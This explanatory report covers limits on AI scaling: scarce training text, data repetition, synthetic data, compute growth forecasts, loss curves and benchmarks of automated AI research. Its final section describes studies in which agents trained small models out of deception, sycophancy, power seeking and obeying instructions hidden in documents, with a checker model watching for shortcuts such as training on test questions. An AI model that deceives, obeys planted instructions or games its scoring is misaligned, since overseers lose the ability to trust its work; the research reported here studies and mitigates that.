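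Nesov concludes from this study that training on the same text for five passes is nearly as good as training on fresh text, and that up to about 15 passes are somewhat useful. He estimates that five passes would get a 2026 training run about halfway to 400 trillion tokens. For a 2028 run of 1,400 trillion tokens, he considers 14 passes through 100 trillion tokens but doubts that this would work well.

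A reader of Nesov's post objected that the largest datasets already contain many texts that cover the same content. Twenty explanations of the same equation may teach a model little more than ten do, so further passes over the data could lose their value sooner than in the small experiments. Nesov replied that scaling laws already account for the falling value of unoriginal text. That is true for text the model hasn't trained on before, but it doesn't establish how many times a model can usefully train on a dataset of 40 trillion tokens.

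Newer studies show that the 2023 formula is too generous in one respect. It allows repetition to become useless but never harmful, whereas too many passes cause overfitting, in which the model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, start from the standard formula for loss,

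L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ.

E is the loss from what no model can predict, the second term is the loss from a model that is too small, and the third is the loss from too little text. An added penalty for repetition, in its simplest form P · R · N/U, grows with the number of extra passes (R) and with the size of the model (N) relative to its unique text (U).

Because of the penalty, once text is scarce, a larger model is often a better use of spare compute than another pass. Lovelace and colleagues used three formulas to choose a model size and number of passes for 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, then trained each model. The standard formula, which treats repeated text as fresh, gave 700 million parameters and ten passes, and the resulting model had a perplexity of 20.4 on new text (lower is better). The 2023 formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, for a perplexity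 of 19.3. Their own formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, for the best perplexity, 17.7.

Repeated training data harms mixture-of-experts models more than dense models, which adds to Nesov's problem. Jha and colleagues compared dense models with mixtures of experts that had the same number of active parameters. At 80 million active parameters, the dense model could train on the same data eight times with little harm, while the mixtures of experts began to perform worse at four passes. They still outperformed the dense model up to 16 passes but had fallen behind by 32. Overfitting depended on total parameters, and a 1:32 model has many times more total parameters than active ones.

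Their study also tested ways to reduce the damage:

- Strong dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training, kept mixtures of experts ahead of dense models even beyond 64 passes. No method fully matched fresh text.
- Mixing repeated scientific papers with fresh web text reduced the harm, but the same trick did not help with code.
- Unfiltered web text read once gave better results than strictly filtered text read 32 times. Jha and colleagues expect an intermediate filter with some repetition to beat both.

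Their largest models had a billion active parameters, and repeated data may start to hurt bigger models after fewer passes. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) reports that mixtures of experts still beat dense models on reused data, but that models with 7 billion parameters consistently got worse after more than two passes. If that held for the leading models, Nesov's figure of five passes would already be optimistic.

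Kim and colleagues asked how far a developer could get with a fixed dataset and unlimited compute. They trained models on 200 million tokens, using up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters and so discourages memorization. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Averaging five models of 1.4 billion parameters each worked as well as the usual recipe would with 3.75 times the text. They project that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would match the usual recipe with 5.17 times the text.

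The usual training recipe in this comparison could already repeat its data, so the gain is beyond what repetition provides. A single small model of 300 million parameters, trained on text generated by a group of eight models, kept 83% of the group's advantage. In a separate test on mathematics, eight models trained on 4 billion tokens beat a standard one trained on 73 billion.

These gains require a lot of compute. The largest models had 140 times the Chinchilla-optimal number of parameters per token. Kim and colleagues expect the improvement to persist with more data, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens, and Llama 4 Scout's dataset is 25,000 times larger.

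### Can models write the missing text?

Developers can also use one model to write training text for another. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) trained over 1,000 models to compare two ways of doing this. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote web pages, either in clear encyclopedic prose or as questions and answers. In the second, it wrote new textbook chapters on topics taken from the web.

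Training on rewritten pages alone was no better than training on ordinary web text, and training on textbooks alone was notably worse. But with large amounts of data, a mix of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Using models larger than about 8 billion parameters to generate the training data did not necessarily make it better.

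A leading company would probably see a smaller speedup. Kang and colleagues compared their mixes with unfiltered web pages, and rewriting messy pages into clear prose brings some of the same benefits as filtering, which companies already do heavily. The choice of baseline can change the result a lot. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), DatologyAI, which sells data curation, reports that its synthetic text trains models up to 7.7 times faster than open web data but only 2.7 times faster than an existing synthetic dataset.

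A common worry about synthetic text is model collapse, where models trained on the output of other models lose variety and get worse with each generation. Kang and colleagues, who trained only one generation, saw no such decline with rewritten pages but did see signs of it with textbook mixes. This is probably because a rewritten page retains information from its human author, whereas a generated textbook adds nothing beyond what the model had already learned. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also stresses keeping synthetic text close to its source. Its method trains the generator to write whatever would most help the model in training, so that the same human text keeps yielding something new.

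A checker could supply information that no human text contains. Another reply to *Slowdown After 2028* proposes a cycle for mathematics and programming. RLVR first makes a model reliable at problems it could previously solve only sometimes. The model then writes many solutions, and developers pretrain a new base model on the ones that pass the check. The new model should start about as reliable as the old one was after RLVR. Given many attempts, it should also solve some harder problems, and another round of RLVR can make it reliable at those. If this works, neither the elicitation premise nor the shortage of human text would limit progress in those fields. The cycle might still level off after a few rounds, and it offers much less for questions that no program can check.

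Nesov suggests that companies may use surplus compute to train on video. Video is plentiful, but predicting the next frame is much harder than predicting the next token, because a frame contains vastly more detail and most of it is irrelevant. It is also unclear how much training on video would help a model write code or interpret an experiment, so video is a weak reason to expect the shortage to go away.

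### What a shortage would cost

A company that lacks the optimal amount of text can still train a larger model on what it has. The table uses the standard loss formula to estimate roughly how much larger the model must be to match the loss of a compute-optimal run when trained on less text. It assumes that the exponents for model size and data are both 0.34, the value that the Chinchilla study found for model size.

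| Text available, as a share of the optimum | Model size needed | Compute needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 2.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 1/3 | 5.9 times | 2.0 times |
| 1/4 | 15 times | 3.8 times |
| 1/5 | 46 times | 9.2 times |
| Less than about 1/8 | No size is enough | No amount is enough |

If the 2026 run in Nesov's example had the equivalent of 200 trillion tokens instead of 400 trillion, it would need only about 24% more compute to make up for the shortfall. With larger shortfalls, the extra compute needed rises steeply, and eventually no increase in model size can make up for the lack of text.

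For the run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the outcome depends almost entirely on the size of the stock of text. To reach the loss it would get with unlimited text, the company would need about 5% more compute with 1,000 trillion effective tokens and about seven times as much with 300 trillion. With 100 trillion, no amount of compute would be enough. These figures come from a formula for dense models and ignore any improvement in method. If Kim and colleagues' factor of 3.75 carried over to this scale, 300 trillion tokens would be equivalent to 1,125 trillion, and the company would need little extra compute beyond what the method itself uses.

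A shortage of text therefore makes progress more expensive well before it could stop it. There is little sign that it has slowed the leading companies so far, as OpenAI's pretraining loss on code has fallen faster since early 2026 than it did before. The risk is to the much larger training runs that companies might attempt around 2028 to 2030, if the stock of usable text turns out to be small and training methods still need as much text as they do now. Nesov acknowledges that people learn from vastly less text than language models do, so more text can't be strictly necessary, but nothing guarantees that researchers will find a comparably efficient method before the text runs short.

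## Will computing power stop growing as fast, and would AI progress slow with it?

The training runs that a shortage of text would affect most also need much larger computers than any in use now. Nesov argued in April 2025 that companies would soon be unable to keep paying for such growth. In *Slowdown After 2028*, he attributes the growth in training compute to chips getting cheaper for the same computing speed and to companies spending more. He calculates that roughly 70% of the recent growth came from increases in spending, which have to stop.

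### The 2025 projection

The table gives Nesov's estimates for the largest training systems of each period. He assumes that a training run lasts three and a half months and gets 40% of the chips' theoretical speed.

| Year | System | Speed (FLOP per second) | Training run (FLOP) | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁶ | $4–5 billion |
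| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁷ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | | 1.5 × 10²² | 5 × 10²⁸ | $140 billion |
| 2030 | | | | $770 billion |

From 2022 to 2026 the speed rises about 160-fold, or by a factor of 3.55 a year. A 2024 system cost about $45,000 for each 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a 2026 system about $22,000, so price-performance improved by a factor of about 1.4 a year. The cost of the whole system rose by a factor of about 2.35 a year. The last two rows assume that the cost keeps rising at this rate. Nesov considered a $140 billion system borderline plausible for 2028, and thought a $770 billion system in 2030 was probably impossible unless AI had become much more capable by then.

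If spending levels off after 2028, only the 1.4 remains. Six years of growth at 3.55 multiply compute by 3.55⁶, or about 2,000. Repeating that increase at the slower rate takes

log(2,000) / log(1.4) ≈ 22.6 years,

which ends around 2050.

The spending limit comes from a guess about revenue. Nesov reasoned that a product mildly useful to everyone in the world earns about $100 billion a year, as the largest technology companies do. That could pay for one $200 billion project every two years, with $140 billion for computing hardware and $60 billion for buildings, power and cooling. If AI can do a large part of people's jobs, its revenue should be compared with the world's wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars a year, and the limit is far higher. The projection therefore can't be used on its own to show that AI will fail to automate research, since it assumes that AI has not become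 that valuable.

### Objections from 2025

Several readers questioned the 22-year figure. One pointed out that the costs include Nvidia's large profit margins, which a company could avoid by designing its own chips, as Google does. Nesov replied that margins make up at most about 60% of the cost of a system. Without them, the same money would buy two and a half times as much compute, which would shorten the 22 years by less than three. If companies made that saving before 2030, it would add to the current fast growth and leave less growth for later.

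Another reader estimated growth from the supply of chips instead of from budgets. He multiplied three yearly growth factors: computing speed per area of silicon (1.35), production of AI chips (1.65) and the share of all chips that one training run uses (1.5). The product is about 3.4, close to Nesov's 3.55. The last factor must eventually fall to 1, because a run can't use more than all the chips. Production growth also slows once AI has used up the chip factories' spare capacity. He expected the total to settle at about 1.56 a year. Nesov reached nearly the same figure by allowing investment to grow 10% a year as the economy and the AI companies grow. That brings the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045, although Nesov expected a crash in the early 2030s and then a recovery.

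The slowdown could also be worse than Nesov projected. Chip designers pay for research out of sales, so one commenter argued that efficiency gains might drop to nearly zero if spending on chips stops growing. Nesov replied that the price-performance trend has survived many changes in what was driving it, and that he was using it as a reference point, without much confidence that it would continue. The time needed depends heavily on this rate. At 1.2 times a year, a 2,000-fold increase takes 42 years.

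A reader who agreed with the projection expected a delay before slower compute growth affected AI progress, because companies need time to learn how to use a much bigger computer and researchers can keep finding better methods with the computers they have. If compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, he expected progress to become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032. He guessed, with low confidence, that if growth in compute and hiring stopped completely, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve in two or three years.

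### Bigger projects take longer

Epoch AI gave a separate reason to expect slower growth even if the money is available. Investors don't know what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so they expand in steps and check the returns from each step before paying for the next. As the steps get bigger, each one takes longer to finish.

| Investment in compute | What the company has to do | Lead time |
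| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About 0 years |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 0.5 years |
| $3 billion | Build a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data center or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

On average, a tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to lead times, and the delays accumulate. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and this was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer lead times to delay this until 2035.

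This is a milder slowdown than Nesov's. Growth from $15 billion to $1 trillion over ten years is still about 1.5 times a year, and if price-performance also improves 1.4 times a year, computing power roughly doubles each year.

The size of the effect is uncertain. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years was normal. Investors could also commit money before they see returns if they trust the forecasts. Epoch AI allowed that a tenfold increase might add only four months. Its argument also concerns a company's total compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share.

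### What companies have built since

The largest data centers have grown almost as fast as Nesov projected. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of 3.3 times a year. The record rose from 80,000 H100 equivalents (each about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second) in August 2024 to 300,000 by June 2025. According to Epoch, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had about 700,000 by mid-2026, at a capital cost of $35 billion. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it.

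Nesov's 2026 system would have had 1.1 million H100 equivalents for about $25 billion. The New Carlisle site had about two-thirds of that capacity and cost 40% more, so each H100 equivalent cost about $50,000, more than double his figure. This suggests that computing is getting cheaper more slowly than he assumed, but the evidence is weak because the site grew in stages and the two costs may not cover the same buildings and power equipment.

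Computing power has grown more slowly worldwide than at the largest sites. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also finds hints of a further slowdown, but they are statistically insignificant and could reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

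If sales keep growing at 2.5 times a year, the total stock of computing power will eventually grow at that rate too. Its growth already seems to be slowing towards that rate. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* put it at 3.3 times a year since 2022, and the more recent figure in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* is 2.6. Part of the slowdown that sceptics forecast has therefore already happened worldwide, though a company can avoid it by taking a growing share of the chips.

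But Li's main result is that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the same year, because agents also depend on memory and communication between chips, and newer chips have improved more in these areas than in arithmetic. Counting FLOP therefore understates what the new hardware can do for long reasoning traces. Even so, according to Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

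Early signs of the spending limit have also appeared. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined cash flow from operations in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to fund further increases through borrowing, outside investors or savings. Companies can do this for years if lenders believe in the returns, but lenders can change their minds more quickly than customers leave.

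### The newest models use less compute than expected

Training runs have not kept up with the data centers. The highest estimate for any model in Our World in Data is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is less than a quarter of Nesov's 4 × 10²⁷ for the year, and less than twice the 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which came out 14 months earlier. At Epoch's long-run trend of fivefold growth a year, it would have been 6.5 times Grok 4's figure. However, about half of the notable models in Epoch's database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate, so larger runs may be missing.

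Anthropic's disclosures suggest the same. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ FLOP, and that outside estimates have typically been too high. In a post quoted in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that this includes models that advanced the frontier, and that many took far less. In a note quoted by Willison (2025), Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, says Anthropic told him in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger.

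A Claude model trained with under 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 used at most five times the training compute of GPT-4, while the largest training systems had grown about a hundredfold since 2022. Both models were at or near the frontier of their time, but the Claude model can do far more. Most of the improvement must have come from something other than a bigger training run. Kaplan likewise says that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

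Nesov lowered his estimates the day after the disclosure, in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread. He noted that, given the word "most", Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. He now guesses about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the company's next big pretraining run, which it has postponed to January 2027. He had expected 6 × 10²⁷, counted in a faster, lower-precision format.

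Many AI chips serve users, and many run experiments. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You says companies put a lot of their total compute into finding out which training recipes work best. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, says they do this because they want to be sure of their method before committing to a long and expensive run. Grok 4 may be an example of what happens when a company commits too early. xAI trained it on an enormous scale, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and some people suspect that xAI lacked methods the other companies had developed.

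A site like New Carlisle could deliver about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a run of three and a half months, 26 times the compute used to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model. At least some companies could therefore train much larger models without building anything new, but they would have to take chips away from experiments and paying customers. The main risk to progress from a compute slowdown is a shortage of compute for experiments rather than for the final training run. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

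### How fast do training methods improve?

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same performance with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) puts many benchmarks on a common scale and estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 1,300 over four years, compared with the factor of at most five in the example of GPT-4 and Claude.

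An estimate like this depends on knowing how much compute each model used. If outsiders have overestimated every model's compute by the same factor, the yearly rate doesn't change. But they have probably overestimated the newest models' compute the most, because training runs have fallen so far behind the projections. If so, methods have improved more than sixfold a year.

Direct experiments give a much lower number. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer datasets improved efficiency 12-fold and the newer recipes 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

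Several things could explain the gap between 1.9 and 6. The experiment leaves out reinforcement learning and anything the companies keep secret. It also uses models trained with about ten million times less compute than the ones Ho and colleagues were mostly interested in explaining. Patel and Han think better model designs mattered mainly because they made large training runs possible, by preventing failures that don't occur in small ones. Better data may matter less at large scale, because a big model has room to learn from text of mixed quality. If data remains the main source of progress, though, the shortage of text could slow algorithmic progress as well as scaling. Patel and Han say they have no particular reason to expect this slowdown, since they did not test synthetic text.

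### What the loss curves show

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published how well their base models predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that better prediction is the root of most progress in AI. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure, called loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, averaged over a test text. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69.

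Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in GPT-4.5, a much larger model. Ord's claim that pretraining had stalled was therefore a fair description of OpenAI when he made it. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that it has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, which means that the typical probability of the correct token rises by about 17% a year, compared with about 2% before then.

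In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives a fairly ordinary explanation for the change, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once, on computers that had become much bigger. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. On this account, the steep part of the curve is OpenAI catching up, and it should flatten once OpenAI has done so. The delay would also be an example of the lag that Nesov's reader described, since OpenAI would have needed about two years to turn larger computers into better base models.

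The published figures can't settle this. Raschka wants to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, but OpenAI has not released that plot. Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI acknowledges that it measured the losses on a small amount of text, and it may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

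The losses of Anthropic's models have also fallen over time. According to 机器之心, the company's chart includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Any slowdown in the growth of compute had not slowed pretraining progress at either company by the end of 2026.

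### Did capabilities speed up?

Loss measures only the base model, so tests of finished models give more direct evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted the later data. On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. The three measures were Epoch's own capability index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and METR's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human before a model's success rate falls to half.

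The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, giving them five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so a change would have been hard to detect. But the result matters for research automation because WeirdML is closer to AI research than a mathematics competition is. Epoch warns that the acceleration may not extend beyond mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

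The timing is evidence against a close link between capability and the growth of compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the speedup in its capabilities index to April 2024, and the speedup in METR's time horizon to October 2024. Growth in chip sales had just dropped from 6x a year to 2.5x. Progress sped up while hardware growth slowed because companies had found a new way to use the hardware. Hardware still mattered, since reasoning models need a lot of chips and the stock of chips was still growing fast.

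Not every company sped up at the same time. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes on LessWrong, reports that the 2024 speedup happened at OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no such break until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. The pseudonymous author suspects that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI, and that neither company has sped up a second time. If so, each company sped up by adopting one new method, and there is less reason to expect the trend to keep getting steeper.

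Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index in November 2026, five points above the previous record and slightly above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), who make this comparison in *The Epoch Brief*, call the score just one data point.

The capability indices do not show the sevenfold speedup seen in OpenAI's loss. METR suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. If it is right, a better base model and better use of long reasoning contribute separately to the final score, so rapid improvement in one need not raise the score equally fast.

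### How much would progress slow, and when?

To estimate roughly how large the effect is, suppose that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose also that training compute grows by a factor of 3.55 a year before the slowdown and 1.4 a year after it. The table compares the pace of progress after the slowdown with the pace before it, for the two estimates of algorithmic progress. In the last column, the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain also halves, because researchers have less new compute for experiments.

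| Yearly efficiency gain before the slowdown | Pace if only compute slows | Pace if efficiency gains slow too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 70% | 40% |
| 1.9 times (Patel and Han) | 51% | 34% |

Progress continues in all of these cases. The main uncertainty is whether methods keep improving if compute doesn't. Nobody has been able to observe this, because both have improved together for the whole period. Some methods work well only at large scale, which is a reason to expect the last column to be closer to the truth in the long run. For the first two or three years after a slowdown, the middle column seems more likely.

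The calculation may also exaggerate the change. It assumes that training runs were growing by a factor of 3.55 a year, but the largest known runs of 2025 and 2026 grew by a factor of only about 1.7. If 1.7 is the real starting point, a fall to 1.4 would hardly be noticeable with efficiency improving sixfold a year, unless it also reduced experiments.

Only some of the predictions can be checked yet. The data centers Nesov predicted for 2026 arrived roughly on schedule, though they cost more than he expected, but the training runs he expected on them did not. Models improved quickly anyway, so a forecast of capabilities based on the size of training runs would have been too pessimistic. The lead times Epoch describes would first slow growth at the largest sites, where the record size was still doubling every seven months when Epoch last measured it, in June 2026.

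Nesov thought 2-gigawatt sites were more likely than 5-gigawatt ones in 2028, with the larger ones following between 2029 and 2031. If spending levels off around 2029 and progress slows two or three years later, the slowdown will become obvious in 2031 or 2032. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, so a limit on compute gives little reason to expect it to miss that date. If a company missed it by four or five years, though, there would be good reason to doubt that its models were still improving at the present rate. An earlier slowdown would probably have to start with a shortage of money, since the largest buyers of chips are already close to spending more than their businesses bring in.

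## How well do AI systems do research tasks that can be scored automatically?

A shortage of text or computing power is unlikely to stop scaling before 2028, so it matters how much AI research today's systems can do. Most measurements of this use tasks in which a program calculates the score on a fixed metric, such as how fast some code runs. Each attempt takes few resources, so an agent can make dozens or hundreds of them.

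This setup rewards persistence. If one idea in 20 improves the score, an agent that tries 100 ideas will find about five improvements, and the scoring program will identify them without the agent having to use judgment. An agent limited to one attempt would have to choose its idea well. The setup also closely resembles RLVR, so models have been trained extensively on tasks of this kind.

### METR's time horizon

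METR measures models by their time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task much faster than a person would. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argues that task length is a useful measure because agents seem to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with any single step.

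METR has skilled people do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no such times, it estimates them. It then runs the model on every task and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 67% of 6-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 33% of 24-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of 3 hours or less, so the horizon for reliable results is much shorter than h.

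From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used an enlarged set of 228 tasks, found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5.3 hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours.

METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year. If it continued from Astra's release in September 2026 until March 2028, OpenAI's target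 date for an automated researcher, the horizon would reach about 32 work weeks.

### Why the horizon is getting harder to measure

The level of the horizon is much less certain than the trend. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The model solved nearly all the tasks, so the estimate depended largely on the few it failed. Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. At $150 an hour, timing three experts on a single 40-hour task costs $18,000.

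The human times are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to account for uncertainty in those times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope.

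If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, their times would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the real growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias without more data from METR.

The curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount, which may not be true. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This probably made some of the growth from GPT-4 (about 4 minutes) to o1 (about 40 minutes) easy. But the similar difficulty of these short tasks can't explain the growth from 5 hours to a work week, which was at least as fast.

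### Benchmarks of single research skills

Other tests cover particular parts of the job. Clark, in *Import AI 455*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, collects several of them.

| Test | What the agent does | Earlier best | Later best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORE-Bench | Runs the code behind a published paper and answers questions about the output | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
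| MLE-Bench | Builds systems for 75 machine-learning competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Anthropic's training-speed task | Makes the training code for a small language model run faster | 2.9 times as fast (May 2025) | 52 times as fast (April 2026) |

On the last task, Anthropic expects a person to need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

PostTrainBench is closer to what AI companies do. An agent receives a small base model (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) and a benchmark, such as AIME or a test of medical conversations. It has to train the model to score as high as possible on that benchmark. The human baseline is the version of the same model that its developer trained and released. In April 2026, the best agents, running on Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, averaged 25–28%, while the developers' versions averaged 51%.

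Both sides had advantages in this comparison. The agents could tune a model for a single benchmark, while the developers had to make one model that was good at many things. But the developers were teams of specialists and weren't bound by a benchmark's limits. The scores are also several months older than the strongest current models, a long time at the rates in the table.

### Automated alignment researchers

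Anthropic has compared agents with human researchers more directly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked agents to correct ten kinds of unwanted behavior in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. For each behavior, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeated the following cycle:

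1. It read a shared survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a training method, and wrote a short paper describing it.
2. A second copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code for shortcuts, such as training on test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
3. The method trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks and posted the result for the other agents.

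For each benchmark, the program calculated the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed. For example, a method that raised a score from 40% to 70% closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark got zero overall.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For all ten behaviors, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

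For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviors. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, compared with $1,200 to pay one researcher for eight hours. The $960 is based on Chen and colleagues' rate of $4 an hour per agent for the model and excludes the chips used for training.

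The comparison favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as a fair contest. The human researchers had no scores to help them improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. If all 150 methods were equally good, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average by luck. The results on the unseen benchmark show that the improvements were real, but the size of the agents' lead over people is unreliable.

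The agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction. They may no longer need human guidance on problems like these, or guidance may matter little when published research already points to a good method. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper, and on power seeking, 95% used another established technique.

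It is less clear whether such methods are good enough for a commercial model. All ten winning methods made the small models worse at following instructions, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. The program allowed this because it rejected a method only when the decline was too large to be due to chance, and its tests were too small to reliably detect declines of that size. In an earlier experiment, nine agents running on Opus 4.6 beat a human baseline on a different safety problem, but the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the method in production, as The Decoder reported.

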